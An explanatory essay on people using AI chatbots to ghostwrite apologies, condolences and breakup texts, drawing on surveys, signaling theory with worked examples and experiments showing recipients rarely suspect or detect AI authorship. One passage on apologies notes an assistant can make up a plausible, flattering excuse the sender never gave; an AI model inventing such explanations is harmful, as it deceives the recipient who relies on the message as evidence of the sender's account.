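# AI ghostwriting of intimate messages and the interests of the person who receives them

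## How AI comes to write personal messages

People ask AI chatbots to write apologies, breakup texts, condolences, love notes and birthday letters, which they send under their own names. For example, a man gets an angry text from his girlfriend about a dinner he forgot. He copies it into ChatGPT, asks for an apology, reads the four sentences it returns and sends them to her as his own.

The exchange has three parties, but the girlfriend can see only herself and the man. He is the sender, who asks for the message and puts his name to it. She is the recipient, who reads the message and has no part in the conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot is the assistant, which here means any AI system that drafts, edits or interprets messages for a sender. When the assistant supplies most of the wording and the sender presents it as their own, this is ghostwriting in the ordinary sense, except that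 the ghostwriter is software.

AI ghostwriting falls under a broader term that communication researchers use, AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined it in 2020 as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" (quoted in Fu, Foell and colleagues, *From Text to Self*, 2024). At the time, researchers were studying fairly modest tools, such as Google's one-tap replies. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people could generate a whole letter from one line of instructions.

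### How much the assistant does

In *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, Albert Stumm describes a box the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park, with a sign inviting passersby to confess an AI secret. "I had AI write my breakup text," one person wrote. Someone else had used AI for an 80th birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother. Another confession read, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text."

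The 2020 definition covers a spelling check, a single birthday letter written by a chatbot, and an entire courtship conducted by one. The AI's role differs greatly across these cases, so it helps to separate them by degree.

| Degree | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and translation | Corrects or translates a text that the sender has finished | A sender with dyslexia checks a note before sending it |
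| Editing | Changes the tone or phrasing of the sender's own draft | A sender asks for a less harsh version of a complaint |
| Co-writing | Supplies some of the sentences or ideas, while the sender supplies the others | A sender opens a condolence note and asks for help with the ending |
| Full drafting | Writes the whole message from an instruction or a pasted text | The apology for the forgotten dinner |
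| Answering a whole exchange | Writes reply after reply, and the sender passes them on | The boyfriend who got "every text" from ChatGPT |

Senders move between these degrees in one sitting. Someone may ask for a full draft, dislike it, rewrite half of it and then ask for a softer last line.

The table also measures only wording, but an assistant can shape a message without writing any of it. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people who had asked AI how to handle a situation with someone else, such as whether to apologize after an argument or stand by their opinion. These people then wrote their own messages, a practice Wan and Hwang call AI-guided communication. Measured by word count, it ranks below a spelling check, but the assistant may have influenced the decision to apologize at all.

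### Why senders ask, and how they use the answer

*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) is the closest look at how couples use AI for personal messages. It draws on 131 public artifacts from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and news features. In 62 of these, people describe their own use of AI on messages to or from a partner. Another 26 come from partners on the receiving end. The rest are commentary, journalism and advice, plus a little satire and advertising.

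The most common motive senders describe is needing help to phrase a feeling they already have. "I knew I was sorry," one wrote on Reddit, adding that every attempt to say so came out defensive. In a 2023 essay, the writer Stephen Anderson described asking ChatGPT for an apology to his wife and later for a "heartfelt reply" to one of her texts. Less often, people turn to the chatbot because they do not yet know what they feel. One user could not tell anger from hurt until they had typed it all out and received a question in reply.

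Wang and Luppi call the work that these senders hand over articulation labor, which means turning a feeling into words that another person can receive, as distinct from having the feeling. The idea refines two older ones. In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild wrote about emotional labor, the work of managing one's feelings to fit social rules. In 2023 the philosopher Ellie Anderson wrote about hermeneutic labor, the work of interpreting one's own feelings and a partner's and dealing with the tensions between them. Both treat finding the words as part of something larger. Wang and Luppi separate it because it is the part that a person can delegate, as when someone who feels remorse has somebody else draft the apology.

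Wang and Luppi predict, and leave for others to test, that people will use AI more when the words are hard to find than when the feeling is strong. People should therefore use it more for an apology in the middle of a quarrel than for an equally emotional occasion that has stock phrases.

The translation story deserves some suspicion, though, because it comes from people explaining themselves in public. A sender who felt no remorse and only wanted the quarrel to end would have good reason to tell it too. Wang and Luppi therefore treat the posts as narratives, not as direct reports of what people felt. The case of the user who could not tell anger from hurt also makes it hard to separate feeling cleanly from wording, because the exchange with the chatbot helped settle what the feeling was. Wang and Luppi accept that if this happens often, the two are better seen as a spectrum.

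Senders often use chatbots to rehearse. They write a draft, ask the chatbot whether it sounds cold or harsh, and revise it before sending it. They also paste in ambiguous texts from their partners and ask what the partners meant. One essayist uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship, and the chatbot replied that her boyfriend was the better communicator. Users describe the finished messages as smoother and more therapeutic than their first drafts, with more "I-statements", such as "I felt hurt when" instead of "you always". One recipient complained that the long emotional messages had begun to sound identical.

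Friends used to do much of this work, but Wan and Hwang's interviewees gave reasons for preferring AI. One man said that asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel "like I owe them a favor". Several said that friends and family always take your side, and that they wanted an impartial view. Many described AI as a last resort when they had run out of ideas. The interviewees were 19 to 30 years old and mostly Chinese, while Wang and Luppi's material is heavily Western, yet both groups turned to AI for the hard conversations in close relationships.

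### The covert triad

Wang and Luppi consider an assistant that fixes spelling to be still a tool. In their view, it becomes more than a tool when it interprets the partner and the situation and proposes what the sender should say and why. If the sender doesn't tell the partner about this, they call the result a covert triad, a relationship that looks like two people talking but includes an AI that only one of them knows about.

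The term draws on the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that adding a third party to a pair changes the kind of relationship it is. The third can mediate between the other two or side with one against the other, and one member of the pair can tell the third things they hide from the other. Couples have always had third parties, but both partners know about their therapist, and either can ask about a friend the other confides in. An AI assistant differs because its part stays hidden unless the sender reveals it, and because it has no stake in how the relationship turns out.

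Some people also use AI with the other person's knowledge. One couple who kept arguing about chores turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and had it "translate" each side to the other. The woman found this helpful "because neither of us had to be the bad guy".

Wang and Luppi's 131 artifacts cannot establish how often AI use is hidden and how often it is open. They picked cases for their richness and searched with phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which tend to find people with a grievance. They expect their collection to overrepresent covert and contested use, and couples who knew and did not mind presumably had little reason to post. The platforms also skew toward young, educated people who are at ease online. The study is good evidence that these practices exist and of how people justify or object to them, but it is no evidence of how common they are.

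### How many people do it

That information has to come from surveys, but their questions fit the subject poorly. Most of them group personal messages with email or with all kinds of writing.

In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adults, 20% said that they had used AI to write an email, and 52% said that they would not consider it. A quarter had asked AI for advice on a personal matter. About 41% use AI to write at least occasionally, and 54% never do. Among those who do, 38% had used it to write parts of documents or messages, 22% had it write whole ones that they edited and sent, and 14% had it write whole ones that they sent unedited. That last group is roughly 6% of all adults, and it includes people who sent only work documents. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), conducted the previous August, 8% of people who write with AI sent unedited text. Some of the rise may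 be noise, because each poll reached only a few hundred people who write with AI.

Verasight, another polling firm, asked specifically about private life. In its *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025), 45% of 993 US adults said they used AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. Only 10% of the sample reported no personal use of AI. By contrast, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half do not use chatbots at all. The questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that Verasight's sample had an unusually high share of AI users, so 45% looks more like an upper limit than an estimate for the whole public.

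In a survey by the market research firm Drive Research that separated texts from emails, 64% of respondents had asked a chatbot to draft an email and 49% had used one for a text. The respondents seem to be heavy users. 72% of them use chatbots at least daily, compared with the 21% of adults in YouGov's April poll who use AI tools that often, so the difference between email and text is probably more informative than either figure alone.

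In a survey of about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 by Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge, roughly 64% said AI helps them build a stronger profile and start conversations or keep them going, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). In Match's 2025 survey of singles, 26% said they use AI in dating, according to Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%*. The two surveys used different questions and age groups, so they don't show a trend, and Match has a commercial interest in the subject. Delegating an opening line to a stranger is also much less serious than delegating an apology to a spouse.

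None of this shows how often people use AI to write apologies or love letters. Getting AI help with some kind of personal message is clearly common among chatbot users, but sending an unedited AI draft to someone close is probably still a minority habit.

Smaller studies have had similar results. Fu and colleagues had 14 people keep a week-long diary of real messages they had changed with AI, which produced 274 entries. The participants found the tools better suited to formal relationships than to informal ones, and more useful when the stakes were high. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) cites interviews with 12 students who, in academic communication, used AI mostly for messages to institutional and professional recipients. An apology to a partner is both informal and high-stakes, which may be why people want AI's help with it and then confess to having used it.

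### Borrowed words before AI

People sent each other messages written by someone else long before AI. Professional scribes wrote letters for those who could not write. Printed manuals offered model letters to copy, and the English novelist Samuel Richardson published one in 1741 that included letters of courtship. Greeting cards supply the verse and leave a space for the signature. Friends also help. Ellie Anderson describes women gathering to decode a man's few words and work out a reply. The best-known ghostwriter of love letters is the title character of Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), who writes to Roxane in the name of the handsome, tongue-tied Christian. She falls in love with the mind behind the letters.

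Some of AI's effects are therefore familiar. Letter manuals must also have made people sound alike, and Wang and Luppi note that advice columns and self-help books promoted the therapeutic style long before chatbots began to supply it on demand. They regard the scale, speed and ease of concealment as new, as well as the fact that the help comes from a machine owned by a company.

The older sources each had some limit that kept the borrowing small or visible. Anyone who opens a greeting card can see that the verse came with it. A manual couldn't address one particular forgotten dinner. A friend could know all about the dinner, but helping took up the friend's evening, left the sender owing a favor, and meant that someone else knew and might talk. Even Christian depended on Cyrano's willingness to write every letter. A chatbot can answer the girlfriend's exact text within seconds, at any hour,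 for little or no money, and the reply looks like every other message from the same phone. The next one takes the sender no more effort than the first. In one of the Reddit threads that Wang and Luppi collected, a wife had learned that her husband used ChatGPT for every card he had given her, including those for Valentine's Day and Mother's Day, and for every apology he had made in several months.

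## What an apology, condolence or breakup message shows about its sender

The cards and apologies became much weaker evidence about the husband in that Reddit thread once his wife learned who had written them, even though the wording was the same. Someone who receives an apology for a forgotten birthday reads it to find out whether the sender understands what he did and cares enough not to do it again, since she can't observe either directly. It rarely tells her anything new about the birthday itself.

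Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term mental proof for an observable act that gives good evidence of something hidden in a person's mind, such as remorse. People often don't need mental proof. If nobody gains by lying, they can just say what they think, and if someone does gain, reputation, social norms or the law may keep them honest. Mental proof matters when people have a reason to lie and little to stop them. An apology can need it even between people who know each other well, because the offense has given the recipient a reason to doubt the sender.

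An act can provide evidence about the person who does it if it demands a sacrifice, such as time or effort, or if it requires knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think a good apology does both. An apology fails if it is heartfelt but gets the offense wrong, or if it is accurate but looks effortless.

### The cost of writing

A costly signal is an act that is credible because it requires giving up more than someone faking it would gain. The economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi each developed the idea in the 1970s, Spence to explain what employers learn from a degree and Zahavi to explain traits such as the peacock's tail. The sender of a personal message mostly gives up attention. Someone who spends an evening working out what to say to a partner cannot spend it on anything else.

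Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, turned this into a model of apology with two kinds of offender. One values the relationship and regrets the harm, while the other would happily exploit the victim again. An apology with cost *a* tells them apart when

*b*ₑ < *a* < *b*꜀ × *w* / (1 − *w*)

Here *b*ₑ is what an offender gains from exploiting the victim once, which is the most that the exploitative type will give up. On the right, *b*꜀ is the value of each future round of cooperation, and *w* is the chance that another round follows. The fraction *w* / (1 − *w*) is the expected number of future rounds, so the right-hand side is the most that the sincere type will give up to keep the relationship.

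Suppose, using invented numbers, that each future round is worth 2.5 to a sender who cares, and the chance of another round is 80%. He can expect four more rounds, so forgiveness is worth 10 to him. It is worth 4 to a sender who does not care. On the same scale, the effort of writing a good apology is 6, but an AI assistant reduces it to 1.

| | Sender who cares | Sender who does not care |
|---|---|---|
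| Value of forgiveness | 10 | 4 |
| Net gain when writing costs 6 | 4, so he writes | −2, so he does not |
| Net gain when writing costs 1 | 9, so he writes | 3, so he writes too |

Suppose also that 60% of offenders care. Bayes' rule gives the recipient's estimate once an apology arrives:

P(cares | apology) = P(apology | cares) × P(cares) / [P(apology | cares) × P(cares) + P(apology | does not care) × P(does not care)]

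Before AI, every caring sender writes an apology and no uncaring sender does. The recipient's estimate of the probability that the sender cares is (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4) = 1, so the apology makes her certain. With AI, all senders of both types write one, and the estimate is (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.6, the same as before she received it. An apology that everyone sends leaves the estimate unchanged, whatever the starting share of caring senders. If only half of the uncaring senders use AI, the estimate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

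In the example, an apology stops separating caring senders from uncaring ones once writing it takes less than 4 units of effort, so an assistant that only halved the work would have this effect. An apology that takes 1 unit can still separate the two in a quarrel so minor that an uncaring sender would not spend even that much effort on it.

The sincere sender can also lose. If the recipient forgives only when she is at least 80% sure he is sincere, he used to spend 6 units of effort and get something worth 10, but now he can spend 1 and get nothing. To convince her, he has to add something that takes more than another 3 units, such as crossing town to apologize in person.

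All of this assumes that recipients consider that the sender may have used AI, and many do not. In this example, a recipient who still treats every apology as proof would be wrong four times in ten.

### Evidence that cost matters

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested their model on 42 Japanese students, who were each told that an anonymous partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. The partner did not exist. Each student then received the same handwritten message, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to write their own message. The others believed the partner had copied a ready-made one for free. The students rated the paid apology as more sincere. Seven of the 21 who got the free apology sent a complaint back, compared with one of the 21 who got the paid one.

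A free, ready-made apology copied out by hand closely resembles what an assistant now offers. But the two groups differed in both fee and authorship, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. A follow-up with written scenarios better isolated the effect of the offender's burden. An offender who waited an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologize scored 4.67 for sincerity, against 3.83 for an ordinary apology. An offender stranded for an hour by a train accident scored only 3.41. People seem to respond to inconvenience the offender chose to bear for them, and much less to inconvenience alone.

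Judging an apology sincere is also different from forgiving the person who made it. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) gave 790 Japanese workers scenarios in which a friend apologized either at the next meeting or by making some sacrifice, such as traveling more than two hours that night. The sacrifice correlated more strongly with perceived sincerity (0.43 to 0.48) than with forgiveness (0.21 to 0.30). People evidently forgive for other reasons too, so an apology that no longer signals sincerity may still end a quarrel.

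The best field evidence of a written signal losing its value comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI cover-letter tool that the site launched in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to work histories. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, which fits the model's prediction that honest writers lose credibility too.

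But these job application letters signaled ability, while an apology has to signal care. The employers were also choosing among about 50 strangers per job, whereas a partner reads one message from someone she knows.

### Things only an informed sender could write

Wojtowicz and DeDeo take their other mechanism, proof of knowledge, from cryptography. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how one party can convince another that it knows something without stating what it knows. The procedure must always pass a person who has the knowledge and almost never pass one who lacks it. An apology works similarly when it describes the offense and its effects in a way that someone who still didn't understand them could not. With an AI assistant, a sender who doesn't understand them can also produce such a description.

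How much a detail in an AI-written apology shows about the sender depends on where the detail came from. Suppose a man forgets a dinner and pastes his girlfriend's angry text into ChatGPT. If her text said that she sat alone in the restaurant for an hour, the apology can mention the hour and how humiliating it must have been, but this shows only that he or ChatGPT read her text. Suppose she had also turned down a work trip for that evening and didn't mention it in the text. If the apology brings up the trip, he probably remembered it himself, unless he uploaded their whole chat history. She can't see what he gave ChatGPT, so she can't be sure which details he remembered.

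The girlfriend can learn more by asking questions. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that a written proof is harder to construct than an interactive one, because it has to answer every possible question in advance. In person, she can ask something the man did not prepare for, but if she asks by text, he can paste that question into the AI too.

### Lazare's four elements of an apology

The psychiatrist Aaron Lazare studied more than 1,000 apologies for a 2004 book. He told The Forward, in an interview titled *Yom Kippur*, that a successful apology includes acknowledgment, remorse, explanation and, if needed, reparation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo attribute a different list to him: identify the parties, describe the incident in detail, recognize the harm and affirm that the act broke a norm. These steps are mostly parts of acknowledgment. *The Right Way to Apologize*, a summary of Lazare's advice,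 puts both the exact description of the offense and the broken moral code under that element. Remorse, explanation and reparation need their own analysis, and the conclusions about them here are inferred from the theory.

A well-prompted assistant can fake most of the acknowledgment in an apology. It can restate the facts it has, name the broken promise and guess how the recipient was hurt, and it lacks only the facts that nobody gave it.

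An AI assistant makes remorse easier to fake, because it can write "I feel awful about this" for anyone. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that the effort of putting a feeling into words used to help show that the feeling was real. Without that effort, the recipient cannot tell whether the sender feels remorse or only knows that the situation calls for it.

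The explanation in an apology can be false. If a man asks an AI assistant to apologize for a dinner he forgot but doesn't say why he forgot it, the assistant can make up a plausible reason, perhaps one more flattering than the truth. People could always invent excuses, so AI mostly makes them more polished, and the recipient can sometimes check the story with someone else.

The assistant can suggest reparation and phrase the promise, but the man still has to cook the replacement dinner. Reparation is the hardest element to fake for long, and it takes effort, so recipients who suspect AI have good reason to care more about what the sender does next. They may not need all four elements, however. IHI's *Why It Matters*, advice for clinicians on apologizing to patients, notes that an apology can work with some missing.

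People want some things from an apology that don't depend on inferring the sender's feelings. *On Apology*, a review of Lazare's book, lists seven needs. They include assurance of future safety, which depends heavily on what the offender is like, but also reparations and confirmation that the victim was not to blame. A sender can give that confirmation in someone else's words and still be held to it later. Diplomats negotiate apologies word by word, and Metapsychology's *On Apology*, another review of the book, notes that such apologies can still serve many purposes.

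In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich asks why apologies matter so much even when the victim already knows everything they convey. One answer, in *An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology*, is that an apology affirms the respect that the offense denied and so gives the victim a reason to forgive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* summarizes the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve conditions for a full apology. The person who caused the harm must be the one who apologizes, and must have sincere intentions, but does not have to write the words. If these accounts are right, a man who means words he didn't write may still have apologized, though his girlfriend has less evidence that he means them.

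### Condolences

Applying Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory to condolences and breakup messages is also an inference, because they discuss neither. Their closest example is a crisis hotline volunteer. The caller takes comfort in knowing that someone cared enough to listen, but loses that comfort if they suspect the volunteer just fed the call into a language model.

A condolence can show that someone stopped to think about the loss and remembers the person who died. It follows no offense, the bereaved person is not trying to predict the sender's future conduct, and the sender usually has little to gain by faking grief. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI tool for writing replies in online mental health communities, describes a similar kind of attention in supportive messages, which can show that another person read the post, considered it and chose to spend time on it. Even participants who found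 the AI-assisted replies helpful wondered whether the responder had really engaged.

Specific memories are the most valuable part of a condolence. A colleague might write that the dead man kept a spare umbrella in his office for whoever had forgotten theirs. This shows that the colleague knew him, and it may tell the family something new. The message keeps most of that value if the colleague supplies the story and an AI assistant only phrases it. A line about how his kindness touched everyone shows almost nothing, whoever writes it. An invented memory is worst, because the family may go on believing it.

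Research on doctors' letters gives this some indirect support. In *Letters of condolence*, a survey of 47 cancer and palliative care consultants in Yorkshire, the most common reason for writing was knowing the patient or family well. In *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families*, Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay (2016) describe such a letter as a chance to recognize the relative's pain and connection to the intensive care team.

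Condolence letters from hospital staff do not reliably help. According to *Implementation and Delivery of a Comprehensive Bereavement Program in Pediatric Palliative Oncology*, one study found that a letter offering a follow-up consultation reduced grief symptoms, while a trial in intensive care found that a letter alone did not and may have made them worse. These results are weak evidence about a note from a friend, but they are a reason not to assume that any kind letter comforts.

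Unsent letters can also harm the people who would have received them. *PeerPen* points out that some of the effort in writing, such as working out how to begin, is only friction. Someone who cared about the dead man but could not find the words may stay silent, and the family may take the silence for indifference. If an assistant gets this person to write, the family has a more accurate idea of how much the person cared.

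### Breakup messages

A breakup message mainly conveys a decision. The recipient seldom needs proof of that decision, since the sender carries it out by leaving. Effort cannot show commitment either. In Ohtsubo and Watanabe's formula, a relationship that is ending has a *w* of zero, so the right-hand side is zero and nobody would give up anything to preserve the relationship. Yet some people spend days on a breakup letter.

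Effort in a breakup message probably shows respect, because it suggests the sender thought the other person deserved an evening's thought and a real account of what went wrong. This evidence is imperfect, since the sender may also want to look decent to mutual friends. A long, tender message may also give false hope to a recipient who is looking for signs that the decision is not final.

A breakup message written by an AI assistant still conveys the decision to end the relationship, but the sender's reasons are more likely to be lost. "We have grown in different directions" could apply to almost any breakup, so it doesn't help a recipient who wants to know what happened. A short, clumsy message that gave the actual reason would tell them more.

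### Fluency, hidden effort and shared history

Writing takes some people much more effort than others, a difference the worked example ignored. Some can write a moving apology in five minutes, while others struggle all evening over two lines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before AI a quarter of the uncaring senders could write an apology with an effort of less than 4, and a quarter of the caring ones needed more than 10. The probability that an apology came from a caring sender was then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a third of those who stayed silent also cared.

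On these numbers, AI lowers the recipient's estimate from 82% to 60%, a smaller drop than the one from 100%. It also lets the tongue-tied senders apologize at all. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that signaling can disadvantage some people and that destroying a signal may sometimes leave everyone better off. AI had a similar leveling effect in the job data, where Cui and colleagues found that it improved tailoring least for the workers who had already tailored their letters well.

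Another problem for the theory is that using AI can take effort. A sender may spend hours with an assistant, describing the quarrel, rejecting drafts and rethinking what happened. This takes as much attention as writing alone, and it may teach the sender more. But effort works as a signal only if the recipient can see or infer it, and the finished text looks the same after three hours as after thirty seconds. The recipient has little reason to assume the sender spent hours, because people usually put in less work. On Freelancer.com, for example, workers sent most AI-written letters with little or no editing.

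If recipients learn of the effort, they may value it. Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said they would see another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort for the relationship. One was close to tears when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, and one called it "a perfunctory act". All the interviewees had used AI this way themselves, which probably made them more sympathetic than most people. The mother had also asked for advice, which leaves more of the work to the sender than asking for a finished apology does. In experiments on AI-assisted apologies, people responded less favorably than these interviewees did.

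The theory is weakest when the sender and recipient share a history. Wojtowicz and DeDeo themselves expect mental proof to matter most before trust exists, as at the start of a romance, and less once people have years of evidence about each other. Under Bayes' rule, if a recipient is already 95% sure that her partner cares, his apology can raise her confidence by at most five percentage points, so she loses no more than that when it stops being informative.

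A long relationship can also give people a reason to be honest, even when their words take no effort. *How online misinformation works* (2025) treats damage to one's reputation as a main penalty for deceiving people, and a partner who apologizes and then repeats the offense soon suffers it. Ohtsubo and Watanabe discuss a model of this kind for female monkeys, whose grunts take no effort. In the model, the others believe a monkey's peaceful grunts until one proves false, so a monkey that expects to meet them many more times does better to be honest.

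AI ghostwriting should therefore do the most damage between people who are dating, estranged or recently betrayed, and the least in a secure marriage. But the case of the wife in the Reddit thread shows that the protection a marriage offers is limited, because her husband's cards and apologies were part of the history she would have used to judge the next one. Once she knew that ChatGPT had written them, she had to rely on how he had behaved instead.

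## What recipients assume when nobody mentions AI

The wife in the Reddit thread found out about ChatGPT, but many recipients never do. Those who never think of AI go on treating an apology as proof of remorse. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested whether people think of AI without a reminder and found no sign that they do.

### One email, four groups

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar recruited 647 US adults online for a survey that did not mention AI in its title or instructions. Each participant imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. In one version, Alex was a close friend with a broken leg, thanking the participant for a month of visits, meals and help. In the others, Alex was applying to be a nanny, applying for a job as a data analyst, or giving feedback on a marketing proposal. ChatGPT wrote every email, and the researchers lightly edited them.

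Some participants learned that Alex had written the email word by word. Others learned that a chatbot had written it and Alex had changed nothing. A third group learned that it could be either, and the rest heard nothing about AI, as with an ordinary email. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, diligence and thoughtfulness. Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale where zero is the average.

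| What participants knew about the email | Mean impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex about the same as people who believed he had written it, and the difference of 0.04 is well within chance. Learning about the chatbot lowered the rating by 1.33, a very large drop. One participant called Alex "so lazy he used AI".

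The people who were told that it could be either had learned nothing definite about Alex, yet they rated Alex 0.30 lower than the people who were told nothing. A reminder that chatbots exist was enough to make them more critical. This suggests that the people who got no reminder had not thought of AI, rather than having considered it and dismissed it. Molnar and other colleagues saw something similar in May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. People judging someone who dined indoors ignored the chance that the diner was unvaccinated until the researchers mentioned it.

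### The implied probability of AI use

Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely the uncertain group thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that someone who is unsure averages the two impressions they would have if they knew the truth, weighting each by its probability. If *I* is a group's mean impression, the implied probability of AI use is

p = (I_uncertain − I_human) / (I_AI − I_human)

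With the means in the table, this gives

p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) = −0.26 / −1.33 ≈ 0.195

Zhu and Molnar report 19.4%, presumably from unrounded means. The figure was 14.3% for the job application, 18.4% for the friend's thank-you email, 20.2% for the feedback and 23.8% for the nanny. For the group that heard nothing, the same formula gives about −3%, effectively zero.

The formula measures belief only indirectly. People might privately think the chance that Alex used AI is above 19% and still rate Alex kindly, because wrongly accusing a friend of using a chatbot may seem worse than being fooled. Zhu and Molnar raise this possibility but do not resolve it.

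Zhu and Molnar call the uncertain group's impressions "overly positive", mainly because so many participants used AI themselves. In the previous two weeks, 45.7% had used it to write or edit a message to someone else. Yet on average, participants guessed that only 42.4% of Americans had ever done so, and only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and other close contacts, the people whose apologies and love notes matter most to them. Zhu and Molnar suspect some wishful thinking, since it is unpleasant to imagine a friend outsourcing a thank-you note. The lower guess for close contacts may also partly reflect what people know about their friends' habits.

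The comparison between 46% and 19% is weaker than it looks, however. The 46% counts everyone who used AI at least once in two weeks, even to edit a single message, while the 19% is the estimated chance that a chatbot wrote one particular email in full. The participants' guess about other Americans may not have been too low either, because only 20% of adults in YouGov's April poll had used AI to write an email. One in five could be a reasonable or even high estimate for an email of unknown origin. The people who were told nothing about AI are harder to defend, since they rated Alex as if the chance were zero.

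### Heavy users are no more suspicious

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants, and published both experiments together in 2026. The new material consisted of a social media post about an internship, an online dating profile, and text messages apologizing for a canceled dinner (Dolan, 2026, *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*). Participants who heard nothing about AI again judged the sender as if a person had written the words.

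This time the researchers also asked how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the words reflected the sender's feelings. People who were told nothing about AI assumed as much mental effort as people who believed the sender had written the message. They treated the message as a costly signal, crediting the sender with effort that nobody had made. Among people who knew about the AI, lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

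In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, an article republished by Katie Couric Media, Molnar compares people who use generative AI at least every other day with people who rarely or never do. Molnar had expected people who often send AI-written messages to suspect others of doing the same, but they did not. The frequent users were slightly more lenient when they knew a message involved AI. When they were told nothing about AI, they formed essentially the same impressions as everyone else. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write an apology to a partner may well take the partner's reply at face value.

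Both experiments used imaginary senders. Participants had not been hurt by Alex, had no years of earlier messages to compare, and could not write back with a question. They also did not see repeated messages, whereas a wife who gets a polished apology after every quarrel may begin to wonder whether AI wrote them. The AI in these scenarios wrote everything, so the experiments provide little evidence about drafts that a sender has partly rewritten. Suspicion did not grow noticeably between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that is a short period, and people have had well over a year since then to become more wary.

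### Why reading closely rarely settles it

A recipient who does think of AI might hope to recognize it in the text. In a study that predates ChatGPT, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions of the kind found in dating, job and Airbnb profiles. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paying them for accuracy or telling them after each answer whether they were right made almost no difference.

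Participants agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, which means they shared some wrong ideas. They took family topics and the word "I" as signs of a human, though both were about equally common in the AI texts. They were more likely to attribute a text with grammatical problems to AI, though such texts were more often human. Nonsense and repetition did indicate AI, and a rule based on those two cues alone would have been right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI texts that matched what readers expect of a human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

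*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average still do not reliably beat chance at recognizing AI-generated content, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that training has raised accuracy only to about 55%.

The latest experiment, from November 2026, resembles the common case in which a sender writes a draft and has AI improve it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models revise six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants saw one original post and three revised ones. They recognized the AI's involvement in 43.0% of the revised posts and wrongly saw it in 22% of the originals. When unsure, they tended to assume a human had written the post. Telling the model not to sound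 like AI did not help hide its involvement. Readers caught 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the instruction was just "Refine this post."

By those figures, a reader's suspicion is only weak evidence that AI revised a message. Suppose AI has revised 20 out of 100 messages, and readers are as accurate as they were in this experiment. They would correctly suspect about 9 of the 20 and wrongly suspect about 18 of the other 80. A reader who suspects AI should raise the probability she assigns to AI use from 20% to about 32%, and if she accuses the sender, she will be wrong about two times in three.

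Readers cannot easily tell where the content came from either. Under one instruction, the model added an idea that was not in the original post. Participants rated these posts as more trustworthy than the ones the model had only refined, although no author had checked the addition.

Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed high school and college students in Vermont, and over 90% nevertheless felt that they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. But they disagreed about the clues. Some said that AI writing is flowery and others that it is plain, and some looked for mistakes while others looked for their absence. The students most consistently associated AI with neutral, emotionless text. Morgenstern and colleagues also analyzed Wikipedia editors' reasons for flagging articles, and found that the editors complained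 of text that was too enthusiastic.

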